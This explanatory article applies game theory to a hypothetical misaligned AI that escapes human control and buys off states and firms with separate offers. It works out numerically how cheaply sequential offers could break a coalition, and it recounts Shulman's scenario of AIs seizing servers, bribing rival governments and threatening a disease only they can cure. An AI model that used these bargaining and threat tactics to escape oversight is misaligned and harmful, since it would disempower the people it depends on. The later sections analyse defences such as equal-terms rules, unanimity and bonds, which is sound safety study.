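# Divide-and-Rule Bargaining by an AI: Separate Deals with States and Firms

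## What a separate offer from an AI would be

Divide-and-rule bargaining by an AI is a hypothetical strategy in which a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers and the public do not share) strikes separate deals with chosen states, firms or factions instead of an agreement with humanity as a whole. The states or firms that receive the offers form a coalition when each would be better off if none of them, or too few of them, accepted. A member that accepts is a signer, and one that refuses is an outsider.

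The name comes from the Latin maxim *divide et impera*, which entered English as "divide and conquer" around 1600. The English jurist Edward Coke quoted the maxim to reject it, recording the reply that members of Parliament would be invincible as long as they were inseparable.

### Why an AI would bargain

An AI would have reason to bargain only when it has escaped full human control but still depends on chips that people make and electricity that people can cut off. Before it escapes, it has nothing to bargain with, and once it can take whatever it wants, it has no need to bargain. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman called large server farms identifiable and vulnerable, and expected a rogue AI to be at its weakest early on for that reason.

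Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, traces human leverage over an AI to the inputs it needs from people, such as labour, chips and power, and the harm people can do to it if bargaining fails. So an AI would want to buy both inputs and forbearance, meaning a promise to leave its data centres alone. It would also want to buy legal standing, because an AI that cannot own property or sign an enforceable contract needs a person, firm or state to do so on its behalf.

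An AI might bargain for these things instead of fighting for them because a fight would destroy part of what both sides want. The philosopher Simon Goldstein makes this argument in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, drawing on the study of war. Suppose an AI and humanity each have an even chance of winning a fight over some pot of resources, and the fight would destroy a fifth of the pot. Each side can then expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot from fighting, so both would do better with any peaceful split between 40–60 and 60–40. Goldstein limits the argument to AIs of roughly human-level power, because a vastly stronger system would lose little by fighting. He also doubts that peace would follow, partly because each side would find it hard to trust the other.

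The 0.4 in this example is each side's *disagreement point*, what it ends up with if the two reach no agreement. Mohseni stresses that bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point. That can be less than the party had before the other arrived, because a strong newcomer can make refusal harmful. A weaker party may therefore accept a peaceful, efficient agreement and still be worse off than if the two had never met.

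An AI can change both sides of this comparison. To make agreement attractive, it could offer a government new technology, money, military help against a rival, or protection from the AI's own attacks. It could offer a company research results that its competitors lack. Shulman expects such offers to include goods whose benefits the recipient can check immediately, because the recipient would have little reason to trust goods whose benefits take longer to check. To make refusal unattractive, the AI could threaten cyberattacks or worse against anyone who doesn't sign. It could also direct its rewards and threats at a leader personally, in which case the country's interests would matter only as much as the leader cared about them.

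Trust is difficult here because a party, especially one that is growing stronger, cannot make its promises believable. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. If the AI's chance of winning a fight over the same pot rises from 50 to 90 per cent over a year, fighting would then bring the AI 0.72 of the pot and humanity 0.08. An AI that agrees today to an even split will therefore do better next year by breaking the agreement, and people can see this before they sign. Goldstein adds that some bargains themselves shift the balance of power. His example is the Golan Heights in 1967, high ground that would give a decisive advantage to whichever side held it, so no division of it could be stable. Server farms are similar, because a state that trades them to an AI for promises of future good treatment strengthens the party whose promises it is relying on.

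### One bargain or many

If humanity could bargain as a single party, refusing would mean that nobody supplied the AI. But when a government receives a separate offer, its disagreement point (what it ends up with if it refuses) depends on what the others do. If it refuses and a neighbour signs, it faces a stronger AI and a stronger neighbour and gets nothing in return.

Economists call the gain or loss that one party's deal causes for others an *externality*. In *Contracting with Externalities*, Ilya Segal (1999) studied a principal who contracts separately with many agents whose deals affect one another. He found that when the principal commits to contracts that everyone can see, the outcome is inefficient because each deal changes what the other agents would get by refusing.

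*Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement* (Che and Spier, 2008) analyses a single defendant who makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to several plaintiffs when going to court carries a fixed cost. The plaintiffs settle for less than their claims are jointly worth, and they do worse the more of them there are. Suppose two plaintiffs each have a claim worth 60, and a trial costs 100 whether one or both of them sue. Together they can expect 120 − 100 = 20, or 10 each, but either would lose 40 by suing alone. The defendant offers the first plaintiff 11 and the second nothing. The first accepts, because 11 is more than the 10 a joint trial would bring. The second no longer has a case worth bringing and gets nothing. The defendant pays 11 in total, when settling with the two together would have cost at least 20.

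Mohseni's model has a similar result about supplies. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, the groups undercut one another, and each gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs the input. Suppliers can get more only at a *chokepoint*, an input available only from a single supplier or from suppliers acting together. This result implies that a misaligned AI could depend entirely on human chip factories and still pay almost nothing for their chips.

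### Two games behind the problem

Game theorists have two standard models of cooperation that is good for everyone and yet fragile. The first is the stag hunt, which comes from a passage in Rousseau: hunters can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, and each could run off after a passing hare. Brian Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives a hunter 4 for a shared deer, 3 for a hare, and 0 for waiting for the deer alone. Put refusing the AI's offer in place of hunting the deer, and signing in place of chasing the hare, and the game for two members looks like this, with A's payoff first in each cell:

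| | B refuses | B signs |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A signs | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If A is sure that B will refuse, A should refuse too, since that yields 4 instead of 3. If A is sure that B will sign, A should sign. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each member believes about the other. Refusing is worth the risk only if A thinks B is more than 75 per cent likely to refuse. A member who has no idea what the other will do, and so puts the chance of refusal at 50 per cent, will therefore sign.

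If the AI adds half a unit to whatever a signer gets, A needs to be 87.5 per cent confident that B will refuse before it makes sense for A to refuse too. The AI can secure both signatures for less by promising 2 extra units to a member that signs alone and nothing extra if both sign. A member that signs alone now gets 5, so A does better by signing whether B refuses (5 against 4) or signs (3 against 0). The same is true for B, so both sign. They get 3 each, when they could have had 4 each by refusing, and the AI never pays the bonus. A credible threat to take more than 1 unit from any member that refuses works just as well.

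That conditional bonus has turned the stag hunt into the other game, the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives, two robbers sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor promises each of them freedom for confessing while the other stays silent. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole; if both stay silent, both get token sentences. The story is itself one of separate deals, since the dilemma comes from the prosecutor's offers. With payoffs that Skyrms uses, and the same two choices as before:

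| | B refuses | B signs |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A signs | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Trust does not help here, because signing gives A one unit more whatever B does. In a single round, two self-interested members therefore both sign and get 2 each, although both would prefer 3. An AI facing such a pair need not add anything to its offer. A government or an alliance could still change the result by paying every refuser more than 1 unit, which would make refusing the better choice whatever the other member does.

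Repetition can also turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms supposes that after each round there is a 60 per cent chance of another, and that a member can follow a policy of refusing until the other signs and signing from then on. Two members who follow this policy expect 7.5 units each over the whole run. One who signs from the start against such a partner expects 7, and two who always sign expect 5 each. Refusing is therefore the best reply to a partner who follows the policy.

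A small payment can break it, though. The advantage of loyalty is half a unit, so paying each signer 0.6 makes signing the better choice whatever the partner does. Both members take the money and finish with 5.6 when they could have had 7.5. If the chance of another round is 90 per cent, mutual loyalty is worth 30 and betrayal 22, so the AI would have to pay more than 8. Separating members therefore takes a larger payment when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. An AI might avoid this expense if its deal ends the series, because a signer would then have no later round in which to fear retaliation.

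In *Divide and Conquer*, the legal scholars Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009) examine the stag hunt and the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an added third party whom the players' cooperation would harm. The third party's tactics include bribes, penalties and sabotaging communication among the players. In the stag hunt, sabotage alone could be enough, because two members who would gladly refuse separate deals together may both sign if neither can find out what the other intends.

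### More than two members

The two-member tables don't cover larger groups, where the outcome depends on how many members sign. The *threshold* is the number of signers the AI needs to get what it wants. Suppose ten firms make some component and the AI needs three of them. A firm is *pivotal* if exactly two of the other nine sign, because its refusal then stops the AI from reaching the threshold. If fewer than two of the others sign, the AI fails whatever this firm does, and if more than two sign, it succeeds. In both cases, a firm that refuses gives up the payment without changing the outcome.

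Voters face the same calculation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a 25-person election, where a supporter's vote decides the result only if exactly 12 others turn out. If everyone knows what the others will do, a turnout of 13 is stable, because the 13 would lose if any one of them stayed home. If nobody can guess what the others will do, each supporter may reason that one more vote would be either futile or unnecessary, and nobody votes. Secret offers would leave coalition members guessing in much the same way.

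A low threshold also makes a coalition harder to hold together. If the AI needs only one signer, every member must refuse, and Skyrms notes, following Hume, that the problem of trust multiplies with the number of people who must cooperate. With the stag hunt payoffs above and ten members who decide independently, refusing is worth the risk only if each of the other nine is about 97 per cent likely to refuse. If the AI needs all ten, any one of them can stop it, though each may hope that somebody else will take on the burden of refusing.

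### Three views and what divides them

One view is that separate offers would break any human coalition, because each member has to worry that another will sign first. Shulman describes this pressure in his conversation with Patel, but he doesn't claim that no coalition could withstand it. Another view is that members can build a coalition to withstand such offers, for instance with an equal-terms rule, which requires the AI to offer all members whatever it offers one. Segal (2003) analysed this kind of restriction in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*. A third view is that separate deals can be harmless or even useful. This is close to Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's argument, as Mohseni summarises it, that rights to own property and make contracts would allow repeated trade from which both people and AIs gain.

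These views differ on several questions of fact. One is whether an AI would keep its promises to its first partners or betray them, as the conquistadors betrayed the local allies who helped them overthrow the Aztecs. Another is whether coalition members can bind themselves in advance, as wartime allies do when they pledge not to make a separate peace. A third is how many parties must refuse the AI's offers, since it is harder to keep every chip buyer and power company in the world united than a few firms at a chokepoint. Much also depends on the externality, or how a deal affects those outside it. If an AI trades one country a medicine for a month's electricity, the neighbours may lose nothing, but a trade of chips for weapons could leave them much worse off. Only in the second case would they have a reason to stand together against the offer.

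## The view that separate offers would break any human coalition

Carl Shulman has described in some detail how an AI might play governments against one another. In the scenario he gave Patel in 2023, computer security has failed, and AI systems have secretly taken over the servers they run on and the software meant to supervise them. They can copy themselves elsewhere and sell their services, but people could still destroy the server farms.

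Shulman supposes that the United States and its allies lead in AI at that point. The AIs contact the leaders of countries that have fallen behind or are on bad terms with the rest of the world, such as North Korea, Russia or China. They ask for server farms or for workers to build robots, all under the AIs' control, and in return offer technology that would let the country catch up. A government that refuses cannot count on things staying as they are, because the leading powers will continue their own AI programmes and another country may accept the offer.

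Threats would also encourage members to leave the coalition. An AI might release a slow-acting disease that only it could cure, so that everyone could see those who surrendered survive while the rest died.

Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman answered that one might hope none would, but that the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could point out that it never elected the officials whose rules it is supposed to obey. It could also say that it bears people no ill will and that treating its partners well later would take few of its resources, which Shulman thinks is not totally unbelievable. If one government refused, the AI could approach another.

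Shulman finds a precedent in the Spanish conquest of Mexico, a comparison he credits to an OpenAI employee. The Spaniards would have lost an all-out fight with the Aztec empire, but their weapons let them win local battles. That made them a *Schelling point*, a point people converge on without arranging it beforehand. Groups that resented Aztec rule joined them, and most of the soldiers who defeated the empire were local.

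An AI might need few such allies if it could greatly strengthen their forces. Shulman recalls that American forces inflicted losses at a ratio of about 100 to 1 in the opening stages of the two Iraq wars, and he attributes much of that to weapons that could find and hit their targets. If an AI could give its first signers a similar advantage, attacking them would soon be too dangerous.

He calls this outcome plausible, and treats persuasion, threats and bribes as a portfolio of tools, none of which is sure to work. His scenario starts from great powers that distrust one another too much to take precautions together, so it is better evidence about how an AI might exploit a divided world than about how it would break up an existing coalition.

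### Three states and one AI

Shulman doesn't work out how much an AI would have to pay for such deals. A small example suggests it could be very little, even when the coalition has formed and everyone understands the situation.

Three states, A, B and C, each have 10 as long as their coalition holds. Once two of them have signed a deal with the AI, it is free of human control and gains 20, and all three states fall to 2, whether they signed or not. If only one state signs, nothing changes except that the signer keeps its payment. The AI makes a single final offer to A, then to B, then to C. All three see every offer and every answer.

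Working backwards shows what A will do. If A refuses, the AI needs both B and C. Once B has signed, C can stop the AI by refusing. C keeps 10 if it refuses and gets 2 plus the AI's payment if it signs, so it wants 8. The AI will pay that to gain 20. B expects this and could also stop the AI by refusing, so B wants 8 too. The two signatures cost 16 together, which leaves the AI a profit of 4. The AI will therefore buy both, and A will end up with 2 and no payment.

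So A's refusal would save nothing. A gets 2 if it refuses and 2 plus a payment if it signs, so it signs for almost any payment. B is then in a similar position, because if B refuses, the AI can pay C 8 for the one signature it still needs. So B also signs for almost nothing, and the AI never has to approach C.

The three states have lost 24 between them, and the AI has paid close to zero. A single government that ruled all three would have demanded at least 24, which is more than the 20 the AI gains, so the two would not have made a deal.

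No state in this example makes a mistake. B and C would lose nothing by signing, because each would receive 8 and fall to 2, which leaves it with the 10 it started with. Only A would lose, and it must sign early to avoid being the state that gets nothing. Signers in this example gain no advantage over outsiders. In Shulman's scenario a signer overtakes its rivals, which would make signing even more attractive.

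The price depends on how much the AI stands to gain:

| AI's gain | What happens if A refuses | What the AI pays in total |
|---|---|---|
| Above 16 | The AI buys B and C for 8 each | Almost 0 |
| Between 8 and 16 | The AI cannot afford both B and C, so the coalition holds | 8, all of it to A |
| Below 8 | The coalition holds | No deal |

If the AI's gain is 12, it can't afford the 16 it would take to buy both B and C, so A can save the coalition by refusing and wants 8 to sign. Once A has signed, the AI needs only one more state and could pay C 8 if B refused, so B again signs for almost nothing. A breaks even, while B and C lose 8 each. If the gain is below 8, the AI can't afford even one pivotal state.

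The AI thus pays less when it has more to gain. If the gain is large, each state can believe that the AI would buy the other states' signatures at full price, so each accepts less to sign. An AI that wanted to escape human control permanently would probably value its freedom highly, which would put it in the top row.

The coalition's weakness comes from having members the AI can do without, so adding members can make it weaker. Suppose a fourth state, D, joins, the AI still needs two signers, and its gain is 12. If A refuses, the other three are in the same position as the original three, and the AI gets its way by paying one of them 8. A now saves nothing by refusing, and the total price drops from 8 to almost zero. If the AI instead needed all three of the original states, each would be pivotal and would want 8. The total would be 24, and an AI with a gain of 20 would give up.

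The timing of the offers matters too. If the AI made three small offers at once, a state that expected exactly one of the others to sign would refuse, because its own signature would free the AI. In one stable outcome, one state signs, the other two refuse, and the coalition holds. To be certain of success, the AI would have to offer two of the states slightly more than 8 each. Approaching the states in turn saves it about 16.

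### Exclusive contracts

Economists first worked out this reasoning for monopolies. A monopolist wants its customers to promise to buy only from it, and some American courts treated such promises as a way to shut out rivals. From the 1950s, Chicago School scholars, including Aaron Director, Edward Levi and Robert Bork, replied that a monopolist could never afford to compensate customers for signing, because customers lose more from a monopoly than the monopolist gains.

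Ramseyer, Rasmusen and Wiley (2013), in *Exclusive Dealing*, give a numerical example of this reply. Each of 90 retailers buys 30 units at $10 while producers compete, and is $450 better off than if it could not buy at all. At the monopoly price of $25, it buys 15 units and is only $112.50 better off, so it would want a bonus of $337.50 to sign. The monopolist can't afford that bonus, because it would earn only $225 from each retailer that signed. The AI would have faced the same obstacle if a single government had ruled all three states.

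Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) found a gap in the Chicago reply in *Naked Exclusion*. That reply assumes that any one customer can keep competition alive by refusing to sign an exclusive contract, but many firms cannot survive on one customer. Suppose there are 100 customers and a rival needs 15 of them to cover its costs. The monopolist then needs to sign up only 86, and a customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too.

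The bonus can be small. In Ramseyer and colleagues' retailer example, competition requires at least two rival producers, who together need 14 of the 90 retailers, so 77 signatures are enough to end it. The monopolist offers $1 for signing. A retailer who signs gets $113.50. One who refuses gets $112.50 if everyone else signs and $450 if everyone else refuses, so each retailer does best by doing what it expects the others to do. Everyone signing and everyone refusing are both stable outcomes, as in the stag hunt.

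A clause in the contract can remove the better outcome, in which every retailer refuses. If the promise binds only when at least 77 retailers sign, a retailer who expects the rest to refuse loses nothing by taking the dollar, so universal refusal is no longer stable. Ramseyer and colleagues credit such schemes to two pairs of economists, Robert Innes and Richard Sexton in 1994 and Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston in 2000. They add that the scheme could stall at 76 signatures, because the next retailer to sign would give up more than $300 for a dollar. The three-state example has the same feature, since a state that signs alone loses nothing.

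Rasmusen and colleagues also analysed offers made in turn. In their example, a monopolist needs 90 of 100 customers, earns 10 from each captive customer and costs each of them 14. Paying 90 customers in full would cost 1,260, against profits of 1,000. But suppose it paid the first 70 in full, for 980. That money would be gone whatever happened next, so the monopolist would be willing to pay another 280 for the last 20 signatures it needed, to earn 300 from the remaining 30 customers. The first ten of those 30 can work out that refusing would not prevent the monopoly, so they sign for nothing, and the others follow. The first 70 can also work out that the plan would succeed without any one of them, so they too sign for nothing, and the monopolist never spends the 980.

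Whoever makes the offers has other advantages. Rasmusen and colleagues note that a monopolist can set short deadlines, which leave customers no time to talk to each other. Customers also know that the monopolist gains nothing from a failed attempt, so they may take the offer itself as evidence that others will sign. A government that received a serious offer from an AI could draw the same inference about its neighbours.

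In a reply also titled *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) thanked Segal and Whinston for improving their analysis and restated their view that exclusion normally costs too much but can be profitable under certain limited conditions. By 2013 they thought that later research had mostly shown that those conditions are unusual, and that courts should keep presuming such contracts legal.

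The main condition is that one customer's refusal is not enough to keep a rival in business. Ordinary markets often fail to meet it. An AI that needed a few server farms and could get them from any of dozens of countries would easily meet the equivalent condition, because no single country's refusal would stop it.

### How refusing loses its value

Segal's 1999 model, in which one principal makes offers to many agents, covers exclusive contracts, corporate takeovers and many similar cases. The principal can leave each agent with only what that agent would get by refusing, so its profit is everyone's total payoff minus the sum of those refusal payoffs. It can raise that profit by increasing the total or by making refusal worse for the agents.

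The AI in the three-state example does the second. While the coalition holds, the total is 30 and the states would keep all of it by refusing, so the AI makes nothing. After two states sign, a state that refused would get only 2, so each state ends up with 2. The AI makes 20, although the total has fallen by 4 to 26. This fits Segal's general result that when deals harm those who stay out, the parties sign too many of them.

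One of his examples is the sale of a single nuclear weapon to one of several competing nations. Each nation's loss depends on which of the others gets it, so a country might pay a great deal to keep the weapon from a hostile neighbour, even if it had little use for the weapon itself. The same would be true of an AI that offered its services to only one side of a rivalry.

The principal can do even better if it can make each contract depend on how everyone else responds. Segal shows that it would then choose the outcome with the largest total and threaten anyone who refused with the harshest available punishment. In the three-state example, the total is largest, at 30, when the coalition stays intact. The AI could charge each state almost 8 for not escaping, with the other two agreeing to set it free if one refused to pay. It would collect nearly 24, more than the 20 it would gain by escaping.

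Such a scheme requires every member to be pivotal, which Segal finds implausible in large groups. If each reply has even a small chance of going wrong, no member of a large enough group can expect their own reply to decide the outcome. Members then treat the outcome as fixed and consider only the terms they are offered. This rules out the elaborate scheme, but ordinary inefficient deals are still possible.

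Segal's 2003 paper found that how much a principal gains by offering agents different terms depends on whether agents become more or less eager to sign as others sign. In the three-state example, the direction of this effect changes as more states sign. If the offers are simultaneous, a state has a strong reason to refuse when it expects one other state to sign, but none when it expects both to.

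### Settling with plaintiffs one by one

The externality in a lawsuit is easier to see because it comes from plaintiffs sharing legal costs. In the earlier example from Che and Spier's model, two plaintiffs with claims of 60 each settled for 11 in total.

Suppose the same 120 is divided among four plaintiffs with claims of 30 each, and a trial still costs 100. All four together could still expect 20 from suing, or 5 each, but any three would lose money, since they would collect 90 and pay 100. The defendant therefore needs to buy off only one plaintiff, for slightly more than 5, and the other three get nothing. Che and Spier prove that the total settlement tends to shrink as the same damages are split among more people. With these figures, it approaches 1.8 as the number of plaintiffs grows.

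The plaintiffs lose even that if the defendant approaches them in turn. When there are two plaintiffs and the first refuses to settle, the defendant will offer the second 10, as much as a joint trial would bring, and the second will accept. The first will be left with a case that loses 40. The first plaintiff foresees this and settles for nothing, after which the second has no case worth bringing either. In Che and Spier's model, the result is the same for any number of plaintiffs, as long as none of them could profit from suing alone.

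Che and Spier find that the plaintiffs do no better when they name the price, at least when they all make their demands at once. The defendant can reject one plaintiff's demand and accept the others, and a plaintiff left alone has to drop the case. Each plaintiff therefore undercuts the rest to avoid being left alone, until they are all asking for nothing.

Some coalitions against an AI would have to share costs in the same way. If ten countries jointly paid to inspect data centres, or to maintain a military force that could destroy them, each country that left would increase the others' share of the cost. The remaining members might eventually give up, even though none of them had accepted anything from the AI.

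### Members who can coordinate

Rasmusen and colleagues thought exclusion was unlikely if customers could easily talk to one another. The customers they considered would all prefer to refuse together and only needed to learn that the others felt the same way. Reliable communication might be enough to hold such a coalition together.

Coordination isn't enough to protect a coalition when the AI can offer different terms to different members. In Che and Spier's model, any group of plaintiffs can coordinate their answers to a set of offers, as long as the plan is in the interest of everyone in the group, and the defendant still exploits them. The same is true of the three states. If A refuses, B and C can discuss their answers, but an offer of slightly more than 8 makes both of them better off than loyalty to A would. A could change their minds only by paying them or binding them in some way.

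*Contracts and Externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2003) takes this view furthest. It assumes that the agents never fail to coordinate, and that an unsigned agent is better off the more other agents are also unsigned. If the principal can approach each agent only once, the principal first makes several agents good offers at the same time. It then approaches the rest one after another with much worse offers, close to the lowest payoff an agent could ever get by refusing. The early signers do well because their departure weakens everyone who comes after them.

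If the principal can keep coming back, the agents may be able to hold it off for a while, and for a very long time if they are patient. But in Genicot and Ray's model they always give in eventually, and even counting the time they held out, they end up clearly worse off than if the principal had never appeared. This result is the nearest thing in economics to a proof that separate offers would break any coalition. It also suggests that a patient coalition could delay giving in to an AI for a long time. That delay would be valuable if people used it to learn how to control AI, but much less so if the AI was growing stronger in the meantime.

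### Disunity without any offers

A group can also fail to unite in the first place. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a conflict between people who oppose the replacement of human workers by AI and the companies and other people who favour it. No AI makes offers in this model, so it bears on separate deals only indirectly.

The two sides fight a series of battles. The human side has split into *m* equal parts and its opponents into *n*, and the opponents have *s* times as much strength in total. The human side wins if at some point it has won *n* more battles than it has lost, and it loses if it has lost *m* more than it has won. A part's chance in each battle is proportional to its strength. The human side's overall chance of winning is then

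q = (1 − (sm/n)^m) / (1 − (sm/n)^(m+n))

except when sm = n, where it is m/(m + n).

In this formula, splitting into more parts lets the human side lose more battles before it loses overall, but it also makes each part weaker and more likely to lose. Against a strong opponent, the second effect is larger. If the opponents form a single bloc twice as strong as the human side, the human side has a 33 per cent chance of winning when united, 24 per cent when split in two and 17 per cent when split in three. If the opponents have only a fifth of the human side's strength, the human side does better in three parts (90 per cent) than in one (83 per cent). Park and Tegmark prove that unity is always best when the opponent is strong enough.

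Unity requires each member to give something up, and in the model any member can veto it. A member agrees only if the expected benefit outweighs what it gives up. Against the opponent that is twice as strong, merging two parts into one raises the chance of winning by about 9.5 percentage points, so a member will agree to merge only if it values victory at least 10.5 times as much as what it gives up.

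Park and Tegmark identify five attitudes that lead members to hold back:

- *Myopia*: members give too little weight to the future, when most of the benefits would come.
- *Naivety*: they underestimate how much the other side's victory would hurt them.
- *Collaborationism*: they expect to gain from the other side's victory.
- *Defeatism*: they think the other side so strong that unity would make no difference.
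- *Complacency*: they think it so weak that unity is unnecessary.

A mistaken belief about the opponents' strength can make a coalition member defeatist. A member who believed the opponents were 20 times as strong, when they were really twice as strong, would think unity raised the chance of victory by only about 2 percentage points. That member would refuse to stay united unless they valued victory at about 44 times what unity required them to give up.

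An AI that wanted to divide people could encourage any of these attitudes. A separate deal is the most direct way to encourage collaborationism, since it gives the signer a stake in the AI's success. Park and Tegmark's evidence is thin, and they call it preliminary. It consists of public statements by AI industry leaders that could encourage these attitudes, and examples of corporate campaigns that split environmentalists. Their model is more useful because it adds human error. The states in the three-state example fail even though they see everything clearly, which real governments would not do.

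### What the argument assumes

The low price in the three-state example depends on the AI's ability to make final offers. Rasmusen and colleagues warn that without this power, a pivotal customer could hold out for the monopolist's entire profit. Suppose instead that each state, in turn, could name a final price. If A refused and B signed, C could demand almost 20. That would leave the AI nothing to pay B, so it would not make a deal with B in the first place, and A's refusal would save the coalition. A would have no reason to sign either, because B could then demand almost 20 and leave the AI nothing to pay A, so there would be no deal. This result depends on the states naming their prices in turn, since the plaintiffs who named their prices all at once drove one another down to zero.

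Offers must also be public. In *Private contracting with externalities*, Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017) found that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium when agents see only their own offers and an unexpected offer does not change their beliefs about what the others were offered.

For a small offer to work, the states must know what the AI stands to gain. If A wrongly believes that the gain is 12, it will turn down a small offer and expect the coalition to hold. The AI will then buy B and C for 16, so the coalition still breaks, but the AI pays more than it would have without A's mistake.

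A must also expect the others to act on self-interest alone. Suppose it thinks that B and C are each 50 per cent likely to refuse at any price, out of loyalty or principle. If A refuses, the coalition has a 75 per cent chance of surviving, because it fails only if both B and C sign. If A signs, the chance falls to 25 per cent, because both must refuse. A therefore wants 4 for its signature instead of almost nothing. Small doubts about whether others are selfish can raise the price a good deal, so it matters how people respond to such offers in experiments.

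Distrust of the AI would raise the price of A's signature without preventing the deal. A signs for almost nothing, so it hardly matters to A whether the AI pays. But A does so only because it expects B and C to accept 8 each if it refuses, and they would accept 8 only if they believed the AI would pay. If they thought it only 50 per cent likely to pay, each would want a promise of 16. An AI that meant to keep its word could not afford the total of 32, so A's refusal would save the coalition. A could then demand a promise of 16 for itself instead of almost nothing, and the AI could still afford that. The price would fall again if the AI offered goods that the states could check at once, like those in Shulman's scenario.

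Finally, the states in the example cannot make binding promises or pay one another. If B and C could bind themselves to refuse once A had refused, A could keep the coalition together by refusing, and would have no reason to sign for less than 8.

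## The view that a coalition can be made to hold

The three states in the example together lose 24 because the AI can approach them one at a time and offer them different prices, and because they cannot make binding agreements with or pay one another. States could change these rules before an AI made its first offer. Che and Spier prove that such changes work in lawsuits. Plaintiffs recover the full joint value of their claims if they commit to accept or reject offers as a group, if they commit to reject unequal offers, or if they can pay one another after seeing the offers.

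The right remedy depends on what the AI does. Posner and colleagues regard "divide and conquer" as a loose name for several related mechanisms. They classify these by the game the members are playing and by the third party's tactic, and they also discuss how policy makers can respond. Each tactic calls for a different kind of response:

| Tactic | Effect in a stag hunt | Effect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma | Possible responses |
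|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes | Refusing is worth the risk only with more confidence in the others | Money now can outweigh the value of later cooperation | Equal terms, unanimity, bonds, payments among members, a single negotiator |
| Penalties | Refusing alone becomes even worse | Loyalty costs more in every round | Compensation, joint retaliation |
| Sabotaged communication | Members who would refuse together cannot be sure of one another | Members cannot tell who signed, so they cannot punish it | Agreement in advance on what to refuse |

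Posner and colleagues also ask when dividing a group benefits society, including in antitrust law. Customers gain when a price-fixing cartel falls apart, and a coalition against an AI would use much the same devices as a cartel. Firms that adopted those devices might therefore need an exemption from competition law.

### Equal terms

Suppose the AI must offer all three states the same price at the same time, and it offers 5. If one state signs, it has 15 and the other two still have 10. If a second state signed, the AI would be free and that state would have only 7, so the other two do better to refuse. States that can talk to one another can settle on this outcome, and the AI will have paid for a signature that is useless on its own. The same is true at any price below 8. Just above 8, each state does better by signing whatever the others do. All three then sign, and the AI pays just over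 24 for a gain of 20, so it would not make the offer.

The states do need to talk to each other. At a price of 5, or even 0.1, all three signing is also stable, because a state that expects the other two to sign saves nothing by refusing. Segal's 2003 paper separately considers banning the principal from offering different contracts to different agents and banning it from steering them towards the outcome it prefers. An equal-terms rule imposes only the first ban, so the AI could still steer the states towards signing if it could keep them from talking.

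The rule must also oblige the AI to accept all three signatures, because an AI that offered everyone 8 but accepted only two would pay 16 and come out ahead. The AI could also get around the rule by offering everyone the same technology, knowing that only B and C had any use for it, or by announcing a low price for everyone and secretly paying B and C 8 each. To catch secret payments, an inspector would need to see everything each government received from the AI, including favours to its leaders.

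Che and Spier show that an ordinary equal-terms clause fails when the defendant makes offers one at a time. In their two-plaintiff case, the clause obliges the defendant to offer the second plaintiff whatever the first accepted. The defendant offers the first plaintiff nothing. If the first accepts, the defendant can offer the second nothing too. If the first refuses, there is no accepted offer to match, so the defendant can still buy off the second as it would without the clause.

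In the three-state example, the AI could pass over A and pay B and C 8 each. It would make a profit of 4, and A would fall to 2 without receiving an offer. The rule would have to let A claim the same 8 afterwards, which would bring the total paid back to 24.

An equal-terms rule can even help the buyer. In separate work, Spier found that most-favoured-nation clauses in settlements reduce what plaintiffs receive and lead to more litigation for some distributions of claims. A defendant that must extend any improvement to everyone has good reason not to improve its offer. An AI bound by such a rule could credibly say that it won't improve its first offer for the same reason.

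### Requiring every signature

The states could instead ensure that the AI needs all three signatures. Each signature then costs 8, for a total of 24. The order of the offers no longer matters, because a state that refuses keeps its 10 whatever the AI has paid the others. Requiring a unanimous vote has the same effect in Che and Spier's lawsuits. It gives a veto to the plaintiff with the worst offer, so the defendant has to offer everyone an equal share of the full value.

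If two of three states can free an AI by handing over their server farms, the third state's vote against it changes nothing. A requirement that all three agree would therefore have to be physically enforced. For example, engineers might design chips that stop working unless they regularly receive codes from all three governments. That would help only until the AI found a way around the codes or another source of chips.

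Unanimity also fails if one member cares little about the future. Suppose C's government expects to lose office soon and counts only a quarter of the loss that freeing the AI would bring. It will then sign for 2 instead of 8. The AI now needs 18 to get all three signatures, and it has that much to offer. An equal-terms rule would still hold, because the AI would need a second signature and would have to offer everyone 8 to get it.

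### A bond that signers forfeit

Each state could also deposit a bond with an outside body that it would forfeit by signing. If the bond is *f*, every state wants *f* more for its signature. C, for example, wants 8 + *f* when its signature would free the AI. If A refuses, the AI needs both B and C and must pay them 16 + 2*f* in total.

With a bond of 1, that comes to 18, which the AI can still afford. A saves nothing by refusing, so it signs for slightly more than 1, which covers its bond. B signs for the same amount, because the AI could otherwise pay 9 to C. The AI pays about 2 in total, so a bond below 2 hardly helps.

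With a bond of 4, signing both B and C would cost the AI 24. A can now save the coalition by refusing, so it wants 12 to sign: 8 for its loss and 4 for its bond. Once A has signed, B can no longer stop the AI by refusing, because the AI would pay C 12 instead. B therefore signs for 4. The AI pays 16 in total and still makes a profit of 4.

When the bond *f* is above 2, the cheapest way for the AI to buy two signatures costs 8 + 2*f*. This cost reaches 20 when the bond is 6, and with any larger bond the AI would lose money however it bought them.

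The bond has to grow with the AI's gain. To stop an AI that gains *G*, the bond must be more than (*G* − 8)/2. If the gain is 28, each state would have to stake all 10 that it has, and if the gain is 100, the bond would have to be 46. States could not rely on bonds alone against an AI that valued its freedom very highly.

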